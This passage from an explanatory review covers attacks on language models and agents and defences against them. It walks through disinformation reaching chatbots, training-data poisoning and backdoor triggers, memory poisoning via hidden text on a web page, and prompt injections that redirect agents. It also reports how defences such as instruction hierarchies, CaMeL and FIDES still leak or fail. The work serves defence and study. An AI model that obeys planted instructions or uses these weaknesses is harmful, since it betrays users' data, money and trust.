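Neither figure measures how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda, because both teams asked only about claims that Russia had spread. If one question in 100,000 concerned such a claim, a failure rate of 33% would affect about three answers in a million. NewsGuard's figure is closer to a stress test because it includes users who want the false answer. The lower figure is a better guide to what a curious person would get from a neutral question. NewsGuard's figure is also harder to check because NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts.

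Alyukov and colleagues also found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%. Only four of those used the links to support a false claim, and about two thirds of the others warned the reader or connected the claim to known disinformation. The rest presented the links as one side of conflicting reports, which gives the sites more credit than they deserve.

The average hides large differences between chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to the network. Grok did so in 6 of its 104 answers, so the remaining 28 answers with links came from Copilot. All the links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, so Copilot linked to the network in 28 of its 80 answers to those questions, or 35%. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers without citing the network. Its errors may have come from training data, other websites or guessing, and an audit of finished answers cannot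 establish which.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. If grooming had worked, they would expect links to the network in answers to all kinds of questions, but they found none in answers about the three widely debunked claims. They add that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects.

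This is a good argument against the idea that the network has corrupted chatbots in general. It is a weaker argument that manipulation plays little part, because a data void produces a false answer only if someone has filled it with a falsehood. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps without targeting them. Lawfare describes a related process in which the Russian operation Storm-1516 passes a story through so many outlets that it eventually appears in search results. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out campaigns that target particular gaps. They also call their study preliminary, and its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so different questions could have changed the result considerably.

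Both audits are also old. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims and linked to fact-checkers. That is encouraging, but by then the audit had led journalists to write about those claims, which helped to fill the gaps in coverage.

### Reaching a model through its training data

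A retrieved page affects an answer only while a search engine can find it. If a developer includes the page in a model's training data, it can influence answers until the developer trains a new model, and those answers will include no link that a reader could check.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how much false text in the training data it takes to make a model produce more harmful content. They used a model to write articles containing medical misinformation, added them to a large public collection of training text, and trained small language models on it. When false text about vaccines made up 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens in 100 billion, the trained model produced 4.8% more harmful content than a model trained on clean data. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost around $5 to generate.

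The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge. Those tests sample questions from across medicine, so they are a reasonable way to find broad gaps in a model's knowledge but a poor way to find errors planted about a single subject. The experiment is less informative about commercial models, which are much larger and whose developers filter the training data and train the models further before release.

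The often-cited figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025). Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes on data that included documents with a rare phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish when the phrase appeared. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 times as much data as the smallest but did not need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

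This result overturned a common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. But the 250 documents taught the model to respond to a trigger, a rare phrase that appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted them. A false claim about vaccines has to compete with every accurate page about vaccines, and the number of those pages grows with the training data. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that 250 articles could make a model repeat a well-known falsehood. They might be enough for a subject that almost nobody else has written about, the training-data version of a data void, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

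It is also unclear how much of the Pravda network's output ends up in training data. Developers often remove duplicates and low-quality pages, which may exclude some of the network's output because it mostly republishes other people's text. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says chatbots' training data has absorbed the material, but NewsGuard's audit cannot establish this for chatbots that also search the web.

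### Reaching an agent through its memory

Some agents keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or the name of a trusted supplier. When a new task begins, software adds the relevant notes to the model's input. A false note can therefore affect answers long after the agent read the page it came from.

ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes an attack on a travel assistant, demonstrated by the security company Forcepoint. The attacker sets up a web page that resembles an official notice about emergency bookings and contains hidden text addressed to AI systems. When the assistant's browser tool fetches the page, the assistant stores the hidden text as a useful fact. When the user later asks for travel advice, the assistant recommends the attacker's fake company. The page is no longer in the assistant's context by then, so the recommendation appears to come from the assistant's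 own records.

Forcepoint's example begins with indirect prompt injection, because the hidden text is meant for the model. But an attacker might achieve the same result with a visible sentence that gives a false telephone number for a real airline, if the assistant tends to save such details. Forcepoint, which sells security products, has shown that the attack can work on an assistant it designed itself. It did not report how often the attack succeeds or find that criminals use it.

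A poisoned memory affects far fewer people than a poisoned training set, usually one user or one company, but it is easier to target. The attacker doesn't have to outweigh millions of accurate pages, since an agent's memory may contain only one note about whom to call when a flight is cancelled.

### Why a planted falsehood needs no instruction

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot when the polling station on Mill Road closes. It closes at ten, but a campaign has published a page that gives the closing time as six, and the chatbot retrieves that page. The page contains no hidden instruction for an injection detector to find, and neither the request nor the answer is forbidden, so a filter has nothing to block.

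A model misled by false documents has still done what its developer built it to do, which is to answer from the text it receives. This makes misinformation hard to place in security catalogues. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, compared each risk in OWASP's 2025 list with CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, but they found no equivalent for misinformation, because it comes from how models generate text and not from a programming flaw.

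In a study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models treat fabricated medical details as real. They gave six models 300 invented patient cases, each containing one such detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. The models treated the detail as real in 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and the settings.

The researchers then added a cautionary prompt telling the models to use only clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty, and the average rate fell from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%. Making the models' word choice less random did not significantly improve the results, as one would expect if the models were following a false premise rather than guessing.

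A single added instruction that removes a third of the failures is useful, but the models still accepted more than two fifths of the false details. The fabrications were also of a kind that caution can help with, because a model trained on a wide range of medical text has some basis for flagging a disease that was absent from it. The page about Mill Road names a real street and gives a plausible time, so even a cautious model has no basis for flagging it unless it can compare the page with the council's own notice.

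## Can training or longer reasoning make a model resist attack?

Omar and colleagues made models more cautious by adding an instruction to the prompt. A developer can also train a model to give some text less authority than other text, or let it reason for longer before it answers. Both measures work inside the model, unlike the classifiers that companies place around it.

### Ranking instructions by source

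Operating systems give some programs more privileges than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared existing language models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking instructions by source, with the developer's system message highest, the user's messages second, and text returned by tools, such as web pages, lowest. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

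A model that ignored every instruction below the top level would be of little use, so Wallace and colleagues taught it to distinguish between lower instructions that fit the higher ones and those that conflict with them. A dealership's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not sell a car for a dollar. They generated training examples of both kinds:

- For instructions that fit, they took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" and split it into parts. They put the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request from the developer.
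- For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. Where no such answer was possible, they trained it to refuse.

They treated every instruction in a web page as a conflict. To produce examples, they trained a second model to write injections that confused the first, and added those injections to search results.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a copy that had not seen the hierarchy examples. Resistance improved on all their main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. Simply describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, and more innocent questions about its system prompt. Wallace and colleagues thought it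 was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### Separating data from instructions

StruQ and SecAlign, two related training methods, teach a model to ignore every instruction in outside text. The developer's software puts the task in one part of the input and the outside text in another, the data part, with markers to separate them. This training suits a task such as summarising a document, because nothing in the document should change the task. It would not suit a general chatbot if the user's own messages went into the data part.

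He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe how StruQ and SecAlign differ. StruQ trains the model on inputs that contain a planted instruction, making the correct response more likely. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that follows the planted instruction, so the model also learns from examples of what to avoid. Both methods used injections designed by hand or generated from templates.

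He and colleagues tested a later version, Meta-SecAlign, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Against five fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 13.5% to 0.8%. They then used a program that rewrites its injection after each failure, with up to 248 attempts per task. This program hijacked the original model in 7 of 40 tasks and the Meta-SecAlign version in 5. The defence also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it, from 40.2% to 29.9%.

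The same program hijacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained with an instruction hierarchy, in 37 of 40 tasks. This shows that a model trained with a hierarchy can still be easy to hijack. It doesn't show how much the hierarchy helped, because He and colleagues had no copy of the model without it for comparison.

### When the label is wrong

These methods teach a model to rank text by its label, which only helps if the label correctly identifies the source. If an office worker pastes a supplier's email into the chat box and asks for a summary, an instruction hidden in the email arrives as part of the user's message and gets the user's rank. The model can look for clues in the wording, but the attacker can write the instruction to sound like the user.

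An attacker may also try to forge a label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that trained models give more influence to any text with a privileged label, so security depends on correct labelling. Better training could even make a forged label more useful to an attacker, because the model would follow it more reliably. The software that assembles the input therefore has to label text according to its source and remove any markers that outsiders have inserted.

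Most published training methods use no more than three or four levels of instruction priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five, with a training method that penalises the model more for serious violations than for minor ones. Extra levels allow finer distinctions, but the software has more labels to assign correctly.

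### Reasoning about written rules

In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed deliberative alignment, in which the developer writes down safety rules and trains the model to work through them before it answers. Asked for a message that imitates a bank, for example, the model might recall the rule on fraud, consider whether the message would help someone steal passwords, and then refuse. This could help with unfamiliar attacks because the model learns to apply a rule, whereas ordinary refusal training may teach it to recognise certain kinds of request. A paper by He and colleagues cites the work as evidence that such reasoning improves resistance to unseen attacks.

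In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) argue that deliberative alignment is limited because the model learns a fixed set of safety rules and needs retraining when they change. They instead trained models to reason about which instruction has priority, whatever the subject.

Zheng and colleagues used 7,192 training examples, none of which contain safety material. In one, the system prompt asks for at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a five-step plan, without special formatting, for a cheap, healthy meal. The model should supply the plan and keep the highlights. A simple program can count the highlights, so the researchers could reward correct answers automatically. Half of the examples contain a conflict like this one.

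The table compares each model before and after this training, with the same prompts and reasoning switched on. The jailbreaks come from the WildJailbreak collection. The injections come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to defeat each other's system prompts.

| Model | Score on conflicting instructions | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
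| Qwen3-4B | 34.3% → 57.2% | 73.3% → 54.7% | 54.8% → 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 63.5% | 64.1% → 41.3% | 49.1% → 32.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% → 66.0% | 49.6% → 31.8% | 50.3% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 91.0% → 92.5% | 38.2% → 24.0% | 11.8% → 6.8% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0% → 38.3% | 88.1% → 71.1% | 39.5% → 57.9% |

It is impressive that practice with formatting rules reduced jailbreaks at all, but the three smaller Qwen models still followed between a third and a half of the injections. Phi-4-mini-reasoning became easier to inject. It also improved from 33% to 72% on the harmless requests in the same test, so some of its earlier resistance may have come from failing to follow instructions in general. Zheng and colleagues did not test automated attackers that adapt to the model.

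### More computation at answer time

Training for security has to anticipate attacks to some extent. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks better when they reason for longer. They did not train the models against the attacks.

In one test by Zaremba and colleagues, the model had to answer a factual question using a web page where an attacker had inserted instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. They also gave the models arithmetic problems along with a block of attacker-controlled text that the models were told to ignore. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

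Longer reasoning made little difference when a program kept rewording requests for harmful information. The program succeeded within a few attempts, however much computation the model used. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity. If an attacker removes the stated criminal purpose from a request, the rules may allow the new version, even though the answer would still help a criminal. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it cannot settle what an unclear rule should forbid.

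Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of computation, without knowing which level they faced. To get a forbidden answer, they needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. They needed 15.6 to 16.8 at the three levels in between, with no steady increase. Zaremba and colleagues then took attacks that had worked at one level and tried them at the others. These succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level, 21% at the third and 19% at the highest, so the last two increases in computation added little protection.

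*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 12 smaller open models. When the reasoning was lengthened from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

The injection test was fairly mild. The planted instructions were unrelated tasks that nobody had refined to defeat the model, and the prompt explicitly told the model not to follow them. Even with 160 times as much reasoning, QwQ-32B still followed a quarter of the planted instructions.

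The benefit of longer reasoning also seems to depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation increases resistance most in models that are already resistant. However, Zheng and colleagues saw no significant gain when they forced their trained 8B model to keep reasoning after it would normally have stopped.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

If a defence relies on long reasoning, attackers have an incentive to shorten that reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and follow attacks more often, though o1-preview resisted the prompt better. They suggest that operators monitor for unusually short reasoning.

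Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, except at the lowest level of computation. The models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. This is another reason to doubt that Rosenbacke and colleagues' control loop should respond to trouble with more reasoning.

Long reasoning also contains more text that could do harm. Wu and colleagues point out that if each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is

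P ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. The real probability varies from token to token, but Wu and colleagues measured a large drop in one 14-billion-parameter model. When they checked its reasoning instead of its final answer, its resistance to injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000.

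This doesn't mean the attacks would have caused harm in 80% of cases, because a model may mention a planted instruction in its reasoning only to reject it. But if a model writes a password in its reasoning, anyone who can read the reasoning has the password, even if the model leaves it out of its final answer. Reasoning that helps a reviewer can therefore also help an attacker. Hiding the reasoning from users solves only part of the problem, because some agents call tools while they reason.

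### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often use one program to find injections that work, then train the agent to resist them. In one study, He and colleagues tested whether a program that finds more injections produces a safer agent. They ran two published programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 simulated tasks and used each program's successful injections to train two small models. Each model learned either by copying correct actions or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries the task and earns a reward for finishing without following the injection.

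The table shows the results for 40 tasks from a different benchmark. Each percentage is the highest success rate among three attacks that the agents had not seen in training. The last column is for PIPETTE, a program He and colleagues designed.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections collected for Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
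| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Injections collected for Llama-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, copying correct actions | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Only the first difference is large, at 8 of the 40 tasks. The others are one or two tasks and could easily be due to chance. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages are higher than they would be for typical tasks.

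He and colleagues think the two older programs kept finding the same few attacks. Once a program finds an attack that works, it earns the most reward by repeating it on other tasks. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a program can satisfy them by rewording the same attack. An agent trained on thousands of these rewordings may learn to resist one kind of attack and remain vulnerable to others.

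PIPETTE sorts successful injections by how they redirect the agent and gives an extra reward for new approaches. It collected the most injections and produced the most resistant agents, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The evidence that variety made the difference is good but incomplete, because a language model judged how varied the attacks were and nobody has checked its judgements against human ones. He and colleagues also say that a lack of variety may not be the only cause.

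The low rates for Llama-8B in the rows for copying correct actions also need caution. After this training on the two older collections, the model completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%, and an agent that completes so few tasks gives an attacker less to hijack.

The complete PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check, in its reasoning before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. For Qwen3-4B, adding these checks raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 57%, but reduced the success rate of one fixed attack only from 3.6% to 2.4%. With the complete system, the program that had hijacked GPT-OSS-20B in 37 of 40 tasks succeeded in 4. That program relied on a small language model, and a stronger model might have done better.

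### Which threats reasoning helps with

Zheng and colleagues also tested all five models against injections and jailbreaks with reasoning off and on, before any extra training. In every model, turning reasoning on reduced the success rate of injections by 18 to 21 percentage points but increased that of jailbreaks by 2.5 to 26 points. The largest increase is partly misleading, because without reasoning that model refused about 39% of harmless prompts, and reasoning nearly ended those refusals.

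The difference makes sense because an injection usually conflicts with a higher-priority instruction already in the model's input, so a model that reasons about the conflict has a clear rule to apply. In a jailbreak, the user is entitled to make requests, and the model has to judge whether this one is harmful. Training can improve that judgement, as it did for all five of Zheng and colleagues' models, but longer reasoning alone has helped much less.

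None of these experiments tested misinformation. In OpenAI's web test, the attacker added instructions to the page but did not change its facts. Longer reasoning would not give a model the second source it needs in the Mill Road case.

Even for injection, a lower average success rate can hide an attack that still works. Suppose 20 kinds of attack each succeed half the time, and training reduces 19 of them to 1% but does not affect the last. The average falls to about 3.5%, but an attacker who uses the last kind still succeeds half the time. If the developer's test does not include that kind, the reported rate will be 1%.

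## Can the surrounding system limit the harm when the model is fooled?

Some attacks still work after training, so other defences limit what the model can do when it obeys an attacker.

### Permissions and approvals

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The agent that ranks CVs, for example, does not need to send email. Without an email tool, it might still follow an applicant's hidden sentence and open the interviewers' notes, but it could not email the notes to the applicant. Sandboxing applies the same idea to the computer the agent runs on. The agent works in an enclosed environment with limited files and network access, so a planted command to delete everything would delete only the files inside that environment.

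Developers can also set permissions for each task. With a defence called a tool filter, a model chooses the tools a task needs before the agent reads any outside text, and software switches off the rest. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 20 against one with the filter. But a tool filter cannot stop an attack that uses the same tools as the task, so an agent that must send money to pay bills could still be tricked into sending it to an attacker.

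For actions like these, the software can stop and ask a person. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, a problem often called approval fatigue. If an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 2,000 comes from an attacker, the user will see a malicious request once every 33 days on average, and may have stopped reading the requests long before then. It helps to ask only about actions that could do real harm.

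Companies also leave some of these decisions to software. Anthropic used auto mode in the browser test of Opus 5, and Willison reports that the company has also made it the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, for customers on several plans. The classifier in auto mode doesn't get tired, but an attacker can try to fool both it and the main model.

### Three dangerous capabilities

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: reading private data, reading text that an attacker may have written, and communicating with the outside world. An email assistant usually has all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

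An agent's channels to the outside are easy to overlook. If an agent can load an image from a web address, planted text may make it add stolen data to that address, and the attacker's server receives the data when the software requests the image. Willison lists more than a dozen products affected by such leaks between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outgoing channel. But users can now connect tools from many vendors to one agent, and may create the dangerous combination without any single vendor knowing.

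Willison's three capabilities concern theft, but an agent can do damage without revealing anything, for example by deleting files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the list to cover such damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
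- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. Meta shows how a developer could apply the rule to an email assistant.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only emails from trusted senders | No summaries of mail from strangers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Almost everything the assistant is for |
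| Outside communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | No unattended replies to new contacts |

An agent may also change configuration during a session. It could search the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The order matters because the web text is still in the model's input when it reads those files.

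The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it depends on the developer classifying everything correctly, which is difficult when a trusted colleague might forward a hostile email. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not cover less severe results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six designs for agents with narrower purposes, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

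| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document wrongly classified |
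| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Make the reading model give false answers |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step that used the request |

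The designs with the strongest protection can handle the fewest tasks. An action selector suits a customer service chatbot that only needs to send people to the right page, but it could not summarise a document, because it never receives the text.

### From two models to CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a reading model without tools handles untrusted text. The reader's answers could carry planted instructions, so ordinary software stores each one under a name such as VAR1 and gives the planner only that name. The planner can use the name to have the software send the answer to someone.

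This protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. If VAR1 is supposed to be an email address, an attacker may be able to replace it with another. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check for this. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how CaMeL works:

1. The planning model receives the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language.
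2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls the reading model, which extracts the information but cannot use tools.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values it would use and their records, then allows or denies the call.

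The planner finishes the program before it receives any results, so it needs a description of their format in advance. An ordinary agent, by contrast, can read a calendar entry and work out which part is the date. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that developers had to document the format of every tool's output before the agents could do a reasonable share of their tasks. This is a modest amount of work, and developers only have to do it once for each set of tools.

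### A report for a named colleague

Suppose a sales manager asks her assistant to summarise the March sales document and email the report to Priya, whose address she supplies. The document is in a shared folder that several outside partners can edit. The planner writes a program with three steps: open the document, have the reader summarise it, and email the summary to Priya's address. The interpreter keeps these labels:

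| Value | Source | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's address | The manager's request | Trusted | No restriction |
| Sales document | The shared folder | Untrusted | The sales team, the partners and Priya |
| Report | The reader's summary of the document | Untrusted | The same people |

An attacker has added a sentence to the document, asking for the report to be sent to another address. The reader processes this sentence and may try to follow it, but has no email tool. The planner never receives the sentence, and the program already contains Priya's address, so the report goes to her.

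The labels matter if the manager gives only Priya's name and the planner's program takes her address from a contact list in the document. The attacker can then replace that address with their own. The reader returns the attacker's address, and the interpreter labels it untrusted because it came from the document. A policy that an email's recipient must come from a trusted source then blocks the call. A second policy, that every recipient must be allowed to read the report, would also block it, because the attacker does not have permission. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes CaMeL policies of this second kind, which can stop a confidential document from going to an unauthorised address even when the reader extracted that address from planted text.

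The trust policy would also block Priya's real address if it came from the document. The interpreter can't distinguish a genuine entry from a false one, so the manager would have to confirm the address herself.

Now suppose the attacker doesn't change the address but changes the March sales figure from £2.4 million to £4.2 million. The reader summarises the document accurately, so the report gives £4.2 million. The interpreter labels the report untrusted, but the policy allows untrusted text in the body of an email because the assistant couldn't send a summary of this document otherwise. Priya is a permitted recipient, so she receives the false figure.

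According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection against a dual-model agent cannot add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. Like the closing time at Mill Road, the sales figure could be false without an injection, and only a comparison with a reliable record would expose the error.

### How FIDES differs

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, also labels data by trust and by permitted readers. When it combines two texts, only people allowed to read both may read the result. Its planner can work step by step instead of writing the whole program in advance. The planner receives trusted results directly, while the software hides untrusted ones behind variable names. If the planner opens an untrusted variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and policies may then block some of its tools.

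This flexibility helps when the next action depends on what the agent finds. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. FIDES can limit the model that reads the emails to answering yes or no. If the planner sees a yes, it passes the event details to the calendar without seeing them. An attacker can cause a false yes or supply a false date, but a single yes-or-no answer cannot carry a new instruction. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results below do not show how well they work.

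| Agent, using GPT-4o | Successful injections | Tasks completed without attacks, average of four settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

Policies stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as real. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after examining them. They generally excluded cases in which the policies had allowed the action, or an attacker had changed some text without altering the agent's actions or leaking anything. The result of zero successful attacks therefore does not cover harms like the false sales figure. Hiding untrusted text let FIDES complete more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies, but still far fewer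 than an agent with no protection.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's own AgentDojo results, in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, which excludes attacks that only change text. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

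That protection would be worth a loss of seven percentage points, but later tests found larger losses. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With its policies switched off, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Banking is hard for CaMeL because many tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, such as a bill it has to pay. The figures are also imprecise, with margins of error of more than 20 percentage points, because there were only 16 tasks.

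CaMeL's policies did stop attacks. None succeeded in the 588 attacked runs that finished with the policies on, compared with 5 of 622 with them off. In two of those five, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which defeated the purpose of planning in advance.

AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to show whether the policies add much protection beyond that gained by separating the planner from the reader. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that none of a selection of its original attacks succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to detect planted text, let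 7.5% of attacks through but completed 90% of the tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may represent a single successful attack.

Many offices would choose PromptArmor based on these figures. The argument for CaMeL is that an attacker who learns to fool a detector can keep using the same method, but no wording can change a policy written in ordinary code. This holds for actions that the policy covers, as long as the labels are right.

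### When labels miss a leak

Labels can become wrong even if the developer assigns them correctly at the start. Garby and colleagues describe a program that starts with a public note saying a customer is rich, and changes the note only if the account balance is low. CaMeL marks a value as secret only when a step that depends on the secret changes it, so when the balance is high, the note stays public even though it now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on the note.

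One such leak reveals a single yes-or-no answer. But CaMeL tries again when a program fails, and Garby and colleagues point out that the code that handles retries is outside the part that tracks labels. An attacker who could force enough retries could extract a secret one answer at a time. About 20 answers are enough to identify any whole number below a million. This would be harder than planting a sentence in an email, because an attacker does not normally write CaMeL's program.

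Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with a computer-checked mathematical proof that rules out this kind of tracking error. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program on made-up data so that it can correct mistakes before reading anything untrusted. The planner can also approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance, which makes tasks such as paying a bill possible. On the banking tasks, Randori completed 75% of runs with GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

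In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and an attacker had replaced the bill. Without advance approval, Randori blocked the attack, but it could not have paid the genuine bill either. Someone has to decide whether the bill is real, because the labels don't show this.

### What 41 defences leave out

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call a task context-dependent when the user allows the agent to act on what it finds, such as paying a bill from a file. They reviewed 41 published defences against injection and concluded that 34, including CaMeL, could not handle such tasks on their own. They class FIDES among the seven that can.

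All 41 defences try to stop unauthorised actions, and 17 also protect confidential data. None protects availability, so an attacker could still trap the agent in an endless loop or make it waste computing power.

Wang and colleagues then tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, using new tasks that depend on what the agent reads. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES. The table shows the results for Progent and MELON, two defences that check an agent's actions.

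| Attack | Example | Result with Progent and MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the action | Planted text makes the agent transfer money instead of checking a balance | Success near zero |
| Exploiting permission to follow a file | The file contains an extra, harmful command | Success near zero |
| Changing a detail | Planted text changes the account number for a payment | Little better than no defence |
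| Faking a condition | A false weather report makes the agent choose the wrong action | Little better than no defence |
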